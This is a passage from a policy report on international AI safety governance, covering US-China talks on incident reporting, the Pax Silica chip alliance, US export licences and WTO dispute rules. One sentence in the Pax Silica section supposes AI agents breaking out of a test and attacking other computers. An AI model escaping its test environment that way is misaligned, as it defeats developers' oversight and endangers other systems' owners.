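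Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thought that Washington wanted the two countries to manage AI risks jointly while the United States kept its lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Daily Sabah that Beijing's key concern included whether Washington would try to contain China's broader technological and economic rise.

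Even if each government is right about the other's motives, both could benefit from a narrow agreement. A shared procedure for reporting accidents would not slow American companies down or require China to accept American leadership. Limits on the models themselves would be much harder to agree on. Chan considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, although he thought Trump found it easier to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead.

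### What the trade talks add

The tariff truce dates from October 2025, when the two governments suspended the worst of that year's trade war. It was due to expire in November 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), they extended it in September to 10 January 2027, and Bessent said this would give them more time to see what they could do on the economic front.

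They also started a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November. Its main task so far is to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The board deals only with non-sensitive trade, such as farm products and holiday decorations, so it would need a wider mandate to take up AI.

Each government could withhold trade benefits from the other. The United States could raise tariffs again or tighten its chip restrictions. China could buy fewer American farm products or restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

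The two countries have used this kind of pressure before. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths. Both sides shelved these measures under the truce. A government can retaliate in this way without a clause in an agreement, though that dispute was over trade and technology, not over whether either country had kept a promise on AI safety.

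No published term ties the truce to conduct on AI. The Korea Times and CBS News, drawing on the two governments' accounts of the September terms, list the AI channel and the tariff cuts as separate results. Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting also treats trade and AI separately. The United States could cite a Chinese failure to report an incident as a reason to let the truce lapse, but it could also let the truce lapse if China had reported everything.

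A formal link may not improve compliance. Bessent said in September that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but had fallen behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also complained about deliveries of rare earths. The two governments extended the truce anyway, because ending it would have hurt both economies. They would probably be just as reluctant to end it over a late incident report. The threat of a smaller penalty, such as delaying some of the planned tariff cuts, would be more credible, if the two sides could agree on who decides whether there has been a breach.

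A link could also harm the AI channel by exposing it to every dispute about tariffs. The two countries will most need to exchange warnings when relations are bad, which is also when trade officials are most likely to suspend their meetings. Bessent and He have easy access to their leaders and regular reasons to meet, but for emergencies the two countries need a permanent office that stays open when the trade talks break down.

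Politics in Washington add to the uncertainty. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised. She also said that Beijing saw an internal fight in his administration and did not really know whom it could talk to.

### The sample commitment between the two countries

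An agreement on the sample commitment would bind only two states, but they could apply it to most of the companies that train frontier models. It would not cover developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. The two governments could also choose whether to pass on warnings that concerned other countries, unless the agreement required them to. They could include military systems, which the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue leave out, although neither government is likely to let the other learn much about its own.

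The plan to exchange good practices for testing is the closest the talks have come to the first clause. It is a useful start, but exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to test a model. Trump has refused to open American technology to China, so he is very unlikely to admit Chinese evaluators, and Beijing would probably be just as unwilling to admit American ones. Each country would therefore have to use its own evaluators. Before a release, its government could send the other the evaluator's name, the test date and a summary of the method, without handing over the model or the detailed results.

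Such a notice would also help with the third clause. The other side can usually see when a company releases a model to the public, so a release without a notice would stand out. The other side could not easily tell whether the evaluation was thorough or took place at all. It might also struggle to establish that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train, unless the developer published the figure. No third party would judge disputes, and each government would decide for itself what penalties, if any, to impose.

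Leaving an informal understanding would be easy, because either government could stop answering the other. A written agreement could require several months' notice before withdrawal. An American president can sign some international agreements without a Senate vote, which would save time, but Trump has two years left in office and the next president could usually withdraw just as quickly.

The two governments have already accepted the idea behind the 72-hour report, so this clause has the best chance of being agreed. But according to the Microsoft executive who addressed the Security Council in November, attackers now typically need less than a day to exploit a newly discovered weakness, so a warning after three days may come too late. The United States and China could promise a short alert as soon as either government learns of a serious incident, followed by a fuller report within 72 hours.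 American officials would also need to hear from companies sooner, since California's law normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident and requires them to tell only the state.

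## Pax Silica and control over advanced chips

While the US government was discussing AI incidents with China, it was also organising its partners to protect the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. It does this through Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members supply much of what a company needs to build advanced AI chips, so together they could withhold something almost every frontier developer wants. But their declarations are not binding and contain no promise to test models. The United States controls chips through its own export licences. It uses these mainly against Chinese companies, and American developers do not need them for data centres at home.

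### How the group began and grew

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, and representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Ng (2025) reported that the declaration was non-binding and that the countries wanted to build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres. An academic told Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea were chosen for their chip factories, Australia for its critical minerals, Britain for its work on standards and intelligence, and Israel for its AI and defence technology.

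The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the founding summit without signing, and Taiwan was a special guest, Asia Times reported. The UAE and Qatar soon joined. By late June 2026 the group had 21 members, including India, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* reports 25 participating countries.

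Helberg told the Financial Times that groups such as the G7 and the G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that he also wanted Pax Silica to help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. At a summit in June, 35 signatories endorsed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI. They promised to promote regulation that favours innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). A government could still require safety tests consistently with this promise, but a company that opposed the tests could cite the promise against them.

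Some Europeans objected to joining at all. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* described the EU's entry as a form of vassalage. It quoted the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who thought the United States wanted to secure the whole AI business, from raw materials to customers who can pay.

### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text and the State Department's announcement.

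The signatories declare that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security. The technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that hostile actors could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also worry that data flowing through these systems could be exposed.

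A frontier model is software, so this definition could cover the theft of a model's weights. It also covers technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the participants' security. A government might cite that phrase if criminals used a model to attack a power grid. The declaration comes no closer than this to addressing the safety of models. A model can also be dangerous while its developer still holds it, for example if AI agents break out of a test and attack other computers. The signatories do not promise to test models, report such incidents or delay a release.

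No clause appears to be binding. The signatories use verbs such as recognise, affirm and resolve, and they include no provisions on ratification, compliance, disputes or withdrawal, which suggests that they did not intend to create legal obligations. Where they mention cooperation on enforcement, they refer to their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department listed five proposals. Four would deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, and "safe harbors" and security hubs for those supply chains. The fifth, on security and resilience, would be the natural place to discuss frontier models, but the department gave only its name. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups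 could deliver within six months. Sharaf, a UAE assistant foreign minister, also discussed the security of AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. That may be a hint that the security group will focus more on keeping attackers out of AI systems than on finding out what the systems can do.

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anews. There seems to have been no announcement by early December that they had signed. All four were already members of Pax Silica.

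### Who makes advanced chips

Only a few companies can carry out the most difficult steps in making an AI chip.

| Step | Main companies | Home | Among the ten San Francisco signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Yes |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | South Korea only |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Yes |
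| Building extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | No |

In 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the rest, according to a study for the US Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen. But TSMC still received about 70 percent of revenue from making chips for other companies in mid-2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

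The two governments with the most control over production are not part of the San Francisco Declaration. The United States has partly made up for this by extending its own law abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip or machine made entirely outside the United States can need an American licence if it is the product of American technology, software or equipment. Rules issued in December 2024 extended this to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-made chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that these rules cover virtually every chipmaking machine in the world, although they restrict sales only to certain destinations and buyers.

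### How an export licence works

Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for commercial chips. A sale goes through roughly these steps:

1. The exporter checks whether the chip is on the control list, mainly by comparing its performance with published limits.
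2. It works out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the destination, the customer, the customer's parent company and the intended use.
3. It applies to BIS and describes the goods, the parties and the use.
4. BIS and other departments review the application. For some destinations they start from a presumption of denial, which means they will normally refuse. For others they decide case by case.
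5. If BIS approves, it can attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips.
6. BIS can check later whether the parties have complied. Deliberate violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also fine companies or bar them from receiving American exports.

The rules for the H200, an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models, show how detailed the conditions can be. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. President Trump had announced the month before that he would allow the sales if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show, among other things, that:

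- the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the chips' technical specifications before export.

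The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. Much like the first clause of the sample commitment, this requires a company to obtain an independent evaluation before it can deliver a product. However, the laboratory evaluates only the chip, and the buyer does not have to show that the models it trains on the chips are safe.

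An export licence also does not guarantee that Chinese companies will buy the chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the Chinese government still has reasons to prefer domestic suppliers.

### What changed for data centres in November 2026

Before November 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies got access to these chips by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which apparently did not require a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, with imports far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

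BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November, one day after the signing in San Francisco. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips can calculate. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

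A data centre operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among connected sites or by renting to a middleman. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. Suppliers must ask data centres how they check who owns and controls their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

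The rule also lets the United States impose continuing obligations on foreign data centres after their chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers must get a licence before it starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

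Exporters now also need a licence for any shipment of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company and the parties file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the UAE, with an exception for some approved companies, though the United States already required licences for most of the Middle East. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Department can add countries to the list and may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

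Singapore and the UAE had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. The new rule also disadvantages Israel, another signatory, because its chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and may face delays unless BIS has already approved them. Any special treatment these governments received for joining Pax Silica did not protect them from new licence requirements.

The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, and security measures in some foreign data centres that received American chips. It was the closest American export controls came to regulating frontier models, and the controls now apply mainly to hardware again.

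### Smuggling and enforcement

Smugglers still get advanced chips past export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is secret and therefore hard to measure. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That would be several thousand chips at most, far below the median estimate for 2024.

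Renting chips is easier to detect than smuggling them, because a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and has to keep records of its customers. But a Chinese company can use other owners to hide its involvement, and BIS depends on suppliers and foreign data centres to identify it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If other countries did the same, governments could compare the number of chips suppliers report sending with the number data centres report receiving.

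The legal position before November is also disputed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered some remote access by Chinese companies, and has told companies that broke those rules to report themselves. Companies that believed they were renting out chips legally may resent this, and they have a reason to stay quiet about past sales at a time when BIS needs their information.

### China's objection

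Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration the day after it was signed, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines (VOA, 2026).

The State Department had answered this kind of criticism when it launched Pax Silica, calling it "a positive-sum partnership" that was not about isolating others, according to The Tribune. The declarations are partly consistent with that description, since the San Francisco text does not name China and a country can reduce its dependence on a single supplier without meaning to harm it. But the signatories want to keep technology from "hostile actors", and the American rule released a day later openly singled out Chinese companies. China can reasonably conclude that the group is directed at it, even if some members joined mainly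 for investment.

This makes Pax Silica a poor place to negotiate with China about safety. It could also complicate the talks between the two governments. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, so Bessent's department helped tighten chip controls while he was negotiating with China on AI. He is well placed to offer easier access to chips in return for a safety commitment, but the rule may add to China's suspicions about American motives.

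### Whether chip controls could support safety rules

Supporters of using chip controls for safety can point out that the US already has a system for setting and enforcing conditions on chip sales. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demands independent tests, customer checks and regular reports, and can cut off a buyer that breaks its conditions. When the department allowed companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy tens of thousands of advanced chips in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. The department could probably also require a buyer to have its largest models tested before release, since the law lets it restrict exports on national security and foreign policy grounds.

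The main problem with such a condition is that it would miss the most important developers. American companies do not need an export licence to install chips in the United States, and most of the closest US allies, such as France and Japan, also receive these chips without individual licences. A safety condition would therefore apply to a developer in Abu Dhabi but not to OpenAI or Mistral, and the UAE would have good reason to call it discrimination. The United States could fix this by imposing the same duty on its own developers, but that would require a domestic law rather than an export rule.

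American allies also disagree about how to use the controls. In December 2026 Congress was preparing to include the MATCH Act in its annual defence bill. The act would further restrict ASML's sales of older lithography machines to Chinese customers, and its servicing of machines they already have. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose these provisions. Both governments might be more willing to restrict sales if they believed that the real purpose was safety.

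The US government has also changed its controls for commercial reasons. It reopened H200 sales in return for a share of the proceeds. After trade talks with China, it suspended its restrictions on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes. So a foreign developer that accepted safety tests in exchange for chips could not be sure that its competitors would face the same condition a year later.

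Every restriction also gives other countries a reason to make their own chips. Huawei sells a range of AI chips called Ascend. In 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that using them risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, which suggests that BIS saw them as serious competition. Huawei lacks EUV machines, so China is likely to trail in the most efficient chips for some years, but developers can often compensate by using more chips and more electricity. In Europe, IO+ reports that ASML, Airbus, Siemens and BMW are exploring a large chip design centre. At the summit where they presented the idea, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology.

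Proposals such as the Secure Chips Agreement would tie access to chips to safety rules. Such a condition might encourage rivals less than a ban does, because a buyer could meet it and keep buying. But meeting it would have to be easier for the buyer than switching to another supplier, so the condition could not be very demanding once good alternatives existed.

### The sample commitment in Pax Silica and in chip licences

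Pax Silica's members could adopt the sample commitment as another declaration, or the United States could write it into the conditions of its export licences.

| | Pax Silica declaration | US licence conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No one legally, though the signatories would make a political promise | Exporters and the foreign customers that need licensed chips |
| What does it cover? | Whatever the signatories agree on | Models trained on licensed chips, but not those trained in the United States |
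| Who checks? | Nobody, unless a working group gets the task | BIS, with help from exporters and independent evaluators |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Fines, or the loss of future chips |
| How does a party leave? | It stops taking part | A customer can buy other chips, and the US government can change the rule on its own |

Licences would be especially useful for verifying the threshold of 10^26 operations. If chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, 750 H100 chips would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. Finishing in three months would take more than 32,000 chips. BIS could use its licence records to see which foreign customers had bought enough chips, and ask only those for evidence that they had evaluated their models. It would learn less about companies that used smuggled or Chinese chips.

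The signatories could have their own AI safety institutes run the evaluations. Six of them (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) helped to found the international network of these institutes. The working group on security and resilience could ask the institutes to agree on a common test, and BIS could then accept the result from any of them. BIS could also require, as it does in its H200 licences, that an evaluator have no financial interest in the parties.

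The clause that forbids releasing a model before it has been evaluated would be harder to enforce. BIS can refuse the next shipment of chips or withdraw a licence, but the chips that trained the model are already in the data centre, and the developer can release the model within minutes. The threat of losing future shipments would work best against companies that expect to need many more American chips. A company that had enough chips, or was about to switch to another supplier, might accept the penalty.

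The signatories could agree on the 72-hour report without involving export licences. They have already declared protecting AI technology and infrastructure a shared task, so they could start by reporting stolen model weights and attacks on data centres to one another. Most of them would benefit immediately, since the same attackers may try several countries. Incidents in which a company loses control of its own model fit the declaration less well, and the US government might hesitate to tell nine other countries about those involving American developers.

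## The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including the United States and China, and sets the basic rules for trade among them. A member that breaks the rules can face a complaint, a ruling and eventually trade penalties. This enforcement system could make the WTO useful for commitments on AI, but its existing rules limit how governments regulate AI and do not require them to regulate it. Any member can block a new agreement from being added to the WTO's rules. Penalties also normally depend on how much trade the complaining member has lost, not on how dangerous the breach was.

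### Is an AI model a good or a service?

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are a useful test case because they bind foreign companies that offer models in the EU. The trade rules that apply to these requirements depend partly on how a model reaches its users.

| How the model reaches the user | Likely category | Main WTO agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a product, such as a car or a medical scanner | Good | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) |
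| Through a website or app, while the model runs in the provider's data centre | Service | General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) |
| As a file that the user downloads | Disputed | WTO members have never settled the question |

The same model can appear in all three rows. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, found the AI Act difficult to evaluate under the WTO agreements, which he considered unsuited to governing AI. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* examines the act under both agreements and notes that it had received little attention in studies of WTO law.

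The TBT agreement covers mandatory rules on the characteristics of goods and how companies make them, as well as procedures for testing whether goods comply. A government can decide how much safety it wants, but its rules must not discriminate against imports or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as human safety or national security. The United States lost a discrimination case in 2012 because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. A computation threshold could break the same rule if a government set it just above its own developers' largest models. The EU's threshold applies to every provider, and France's Mistral has probably trained at least one model above it, so discrimination would be difficult to prove.

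Some of the duties the EU imposes would fit poorly under the TBT agreement even if models counted as goods. Evaluating a model is much like testing a product, but the duties to report incidents and protect models from theft govern a company's conduct rather than its product.

Most people use frontier models online, so the GATS probably matters more. Its main rules on opening markets apply only to the services that a member has listed. The EU has listed computer services, which probably include much of what AI companies sell. If the EU barred a foreign model from its market, the developer's government could complain that the EU had broken its commitment to allow access. The EU could reply that the ban was necessary to protect human life or public order, both of which are grounds for a general exception under the GATS. It would have to show that it treated European models the same way.

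### What a government must notify and justify

Under the TBT agreement, a government must notify other members of a draft rule that may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. It must do so early enough to take their comments into account. The TBT Committee, which includes all members, recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. If another member asks, the government must explain why the rule is justified. It can skip the waiting period for an urgent safety problem, so the procedure would not prevent a quick response to a dangerous model. The GATS is less demanding. Governments must publish their rules and report important changes once a year, but they do not have to invite comments on drafts.

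The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade in 2021. The European Parliament and the member states added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations, so other governments had less chance to comment on the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI.

A rule that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, which gives technical standards some legal weight. If governments accepted the ITU's benchmarking recommendation as the relevant standard for testing models, for example, a country whose tests differed from it might have to explain why.

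Members can also raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee, which leads to a discussion but not a ruling. Azevedo (2025) used data on notifications and trade concerns to examine how the TBT agreement could reduce conflicts between national AI rules. The EU's cybersecurity rules, which overlap with AI regulation, have already attracted complaints. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists a concern from China about requirements for products with digital elements, which include software. In 2026 China also objected at the WTO to a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, according to Yicai Global's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*. China wanted the EU to remove provisions on "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" and threatened countermeasures if the EU discriminated against Chinese firms.

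Governments do answer such objections. The European Union (2026), for example, replied in writing to China's comments on another draft, about digitalisation in its product rules. The committee could therefore help governments compare their AI rules and avoid accidental conflicts. But members use it to complain about rules that restrict their exports. A government that lets its developers release untested models does not restrict anyone's exports, so other members would have no such complaint to raise.

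### The e-commerce agreement

The WTO's agreement on electronic commerce is the best guide to what would happen if a group of members negotiated an AI agreement there. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 71 members began exploratory work in December 2017. In January 2019, 77 members announced negotiations, and in December 2024, 71 members circulated the agreed text. The agreement covers matters such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and spam, and it bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties.

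The text of the e-commerce agreement, reproduced in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), has no article on AI. The preamble refers to the safe and responsible development of digital technologies, and under Article 17 the parties "shall endeavour to" cooperate on cybersecurity incidents and share information. They only have to try, even though the negotiators had spent years on mostly technical subjects and the United States had not joined the final text.

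The participants wanted to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the treaty that founded the WTO, which contains agreements that bind only the members that accept them. But adding one requires a consensus of all WTO members, meaning that no member present formally objects. The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, failed to reach consensus in February and December 2025. India was one of the main opponents, according to Reuters' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules*.

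India argues that such deals let small groups shape the rules and weaken the WTO as a body for all its members. It has some reason to worry, because if most large economies adopt a rule among themselves, a country that stayed out may later have to accept it without having influenced the text. India also wants safeguards for plurilateral agreements in place before the WTO adds any of them, according to Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO's Geneva meeting*. It proposed some in September 2026, but according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), it would take a long time to find out whether India was softening its position.

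### Yaoundé and the interim arrangement

WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They did not agree to add the e-commerce agreement to the rulebook. They also failed to renew a worldwide ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which members had repeatedly extended since 1998, and it lapsed. The New Indian Express's *WTO’s Ministerial meeting ends without consensus on issues like e-commerce, IFD* reports that Brazil blocked a compromise on the ban because it wanted progress on agriculture. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that India blocked a separate investment agreement that 165 of the 166 members supported.

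On 28 March, 67 members decided to apply the e-commerce agreement among themselves while they continued to seek consensus. (Reuters counted 66, probably because it left out the EU, which is a WTO member alongside its 27 countries.) The group includes China, Japan, Britain and the EU, but not the United States. The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance, and the EU's acceptance counts as 27. There are only 39 other participants, so the agreement cannot take effect without the EU's acceptance unless more members join.

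The group's coordinators called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" target for reaching 45, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. The Commission proposed in July that the EU accept the agreement, but acceptance also requires the European Parliament's consent. Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026).

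Even the interim arrangement has caused a dispute. The participants asked the WTO's director-general to receive the acceptances and its secretariat to provide support. Pakistan accepted the substance of the agreement but objected that members had not approved this use of WTO institutions, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States argued that the text was not a WTO agreement. The EU replied that nothing in WTO law stops members from applying an agreement before the WTO adds it to Annex 4, according to *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported that the United States and the EU were still arguing in October about the director-general's role.

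### What this means for an AI agreement

An AI agreement would face the same consensus rule and more opposition. India or Pakistan could object on principle, even if the United States and China both supported the text. A member could also block it to gain something on an unrelated subject, as Brazil did with the ban on duties.

Willing governments could follow the e-commerce group and apply an AI agreement among themselves. The United States does not object to small groups as such. After the ban on e-commerce duties lapsed, it and 18 other members agreed among themselves not to charge them, according to Nation Thailand's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*. But a separate AI agreement would need its own dispute procedure, and its members might have to pay for their own staff if others refused to let the WTO's secretariat help. They would then have little reason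 to negotiate at the WTO rather than elsewhere.

WTO members might also add promises on AI to their lists of commitments under the GATS, which does not require a new agreement. About 70 members did this with rules on licensing for service companies, which took effect in 2024 after objections from India and South Africa had delayed them. Such commitments can also require governments to regulate. In the 1990s many members promised in their GATS lists to prevent dominant telephone companies from abusing their position, and in 2004 Mexico lost a case because it had failed to do so. A promise to have AI services evaluated would be similar, since it also concerns what a government requires of its own companies. A model that a developer gives away for free would be harder to cover, because the lists concern trade in services.

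### How a complaint proceeds

A dispute under the WTO's normal rules has these stages:

1. The complaining government asks the other for consultations, which usually last up to 60 days.
2. If they fail, it asks for a panel, normally of three people. The defendant can block the first request but not the second. Russia obtained a panel on the EU's carbon border charge in this way on 25 September 2026, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026).
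3. The panel hears both sides and decides whether the defendant has broken the rules. This should take six to nine months but often takes longer.
4. Either side can appeal on points of law.
5. If the defendant loses, it gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
6. If it still has not complied, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits. Arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree.

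WTO members adopt a ruling or authorise retaliation unless all of them, including the country that won the case, agree not to. A powerful defendant therefore cannot veto either decision, unlike a permanent member of the UN Security Council facing sanctions.

A defendant that loses before a WTO panel can also block the ruling by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven judges and needed three for each case. The United States blocked new appointments because it believed that the judges had gone beyond their powers, and by December 2019 only one was left. Since then the body has been unable to hear new appeals, but governments can still file them. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

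A group of members agreed in 2020 to send their appeals to arbitrators instead. The EU, China, Japan, Canada and Britain now belong to this arrangement, but the United States and India do not. Participants can again get a final ruling in disputes with each other, so China could use the arrangement to pursue a complaint against the EU to the end, but neither could use it against the United States. The World Economic Forum noted that the arrangement gives companies some legal certainty but does not resolve the underlying gap.

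The e-commerce agreement avoids the problem by making arbitration of appeals part of the treaty. An AI agreement could do the same, so every government that joined would accept final rulings from the start. A weakness of the e-commerce agreement's interim version is that it applies the WTO's dispute rules only to that agreement, so a government that won a case could apparently withdraw only benefits the agreement provides. For example, it might charge customs duties on the loser's downloads, but raising tariffs on the loser's cars would break WTO rules.

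### How large a penalty can be

Retaliation must normally equal the trade benefits that the winner has lost. This calculation was important in the dispute between Antigua and Barbuda and the United States over online gambling. Antigua complained in 2003 that American laws shut out its gambling websites. The United States defended the laws as necessary to protect public morals. The Appellate Body accepted much of this defence in 2005, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to domestic companies taking online bets on horse races.

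When the United States did not comply, Antigua asked to withdraw benefits worth about 3.4 billion dollars a year, more than twice the size of its economy. The United States put the figure at no more than 500,000 dollars. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed 21 million. Antigua had assumed that the United States would have had to open its whole market for online gambling. The arbitrators thought it more reasonable to assume that the United States would have opened only online betting on horse races, so they counted only the revenue Antigua was losing from that betting.

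Suppose an American developer released a model without the evaluation that a WTO agreement required, and criminals used the model to attack hospitals in Japan. The damage might run to billions of dollars, but the missing evaluation would not have reduced Japan's exports, so the arbitrators could find a breach and still allow little or no retaliation. Japan might have a better claim if the untested model had taken customers from Japanese developers that had waited for their own evaluations, but the penalty would still reflect those lost sales and not the harm to hospitals.

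Retaliation is also meant to bring about compliance, and does not usually compensate for past harm. The United States could have the model evaluated within the time it was given to comply and face no penalty, even though the model might by then have been on the market for two or three years.

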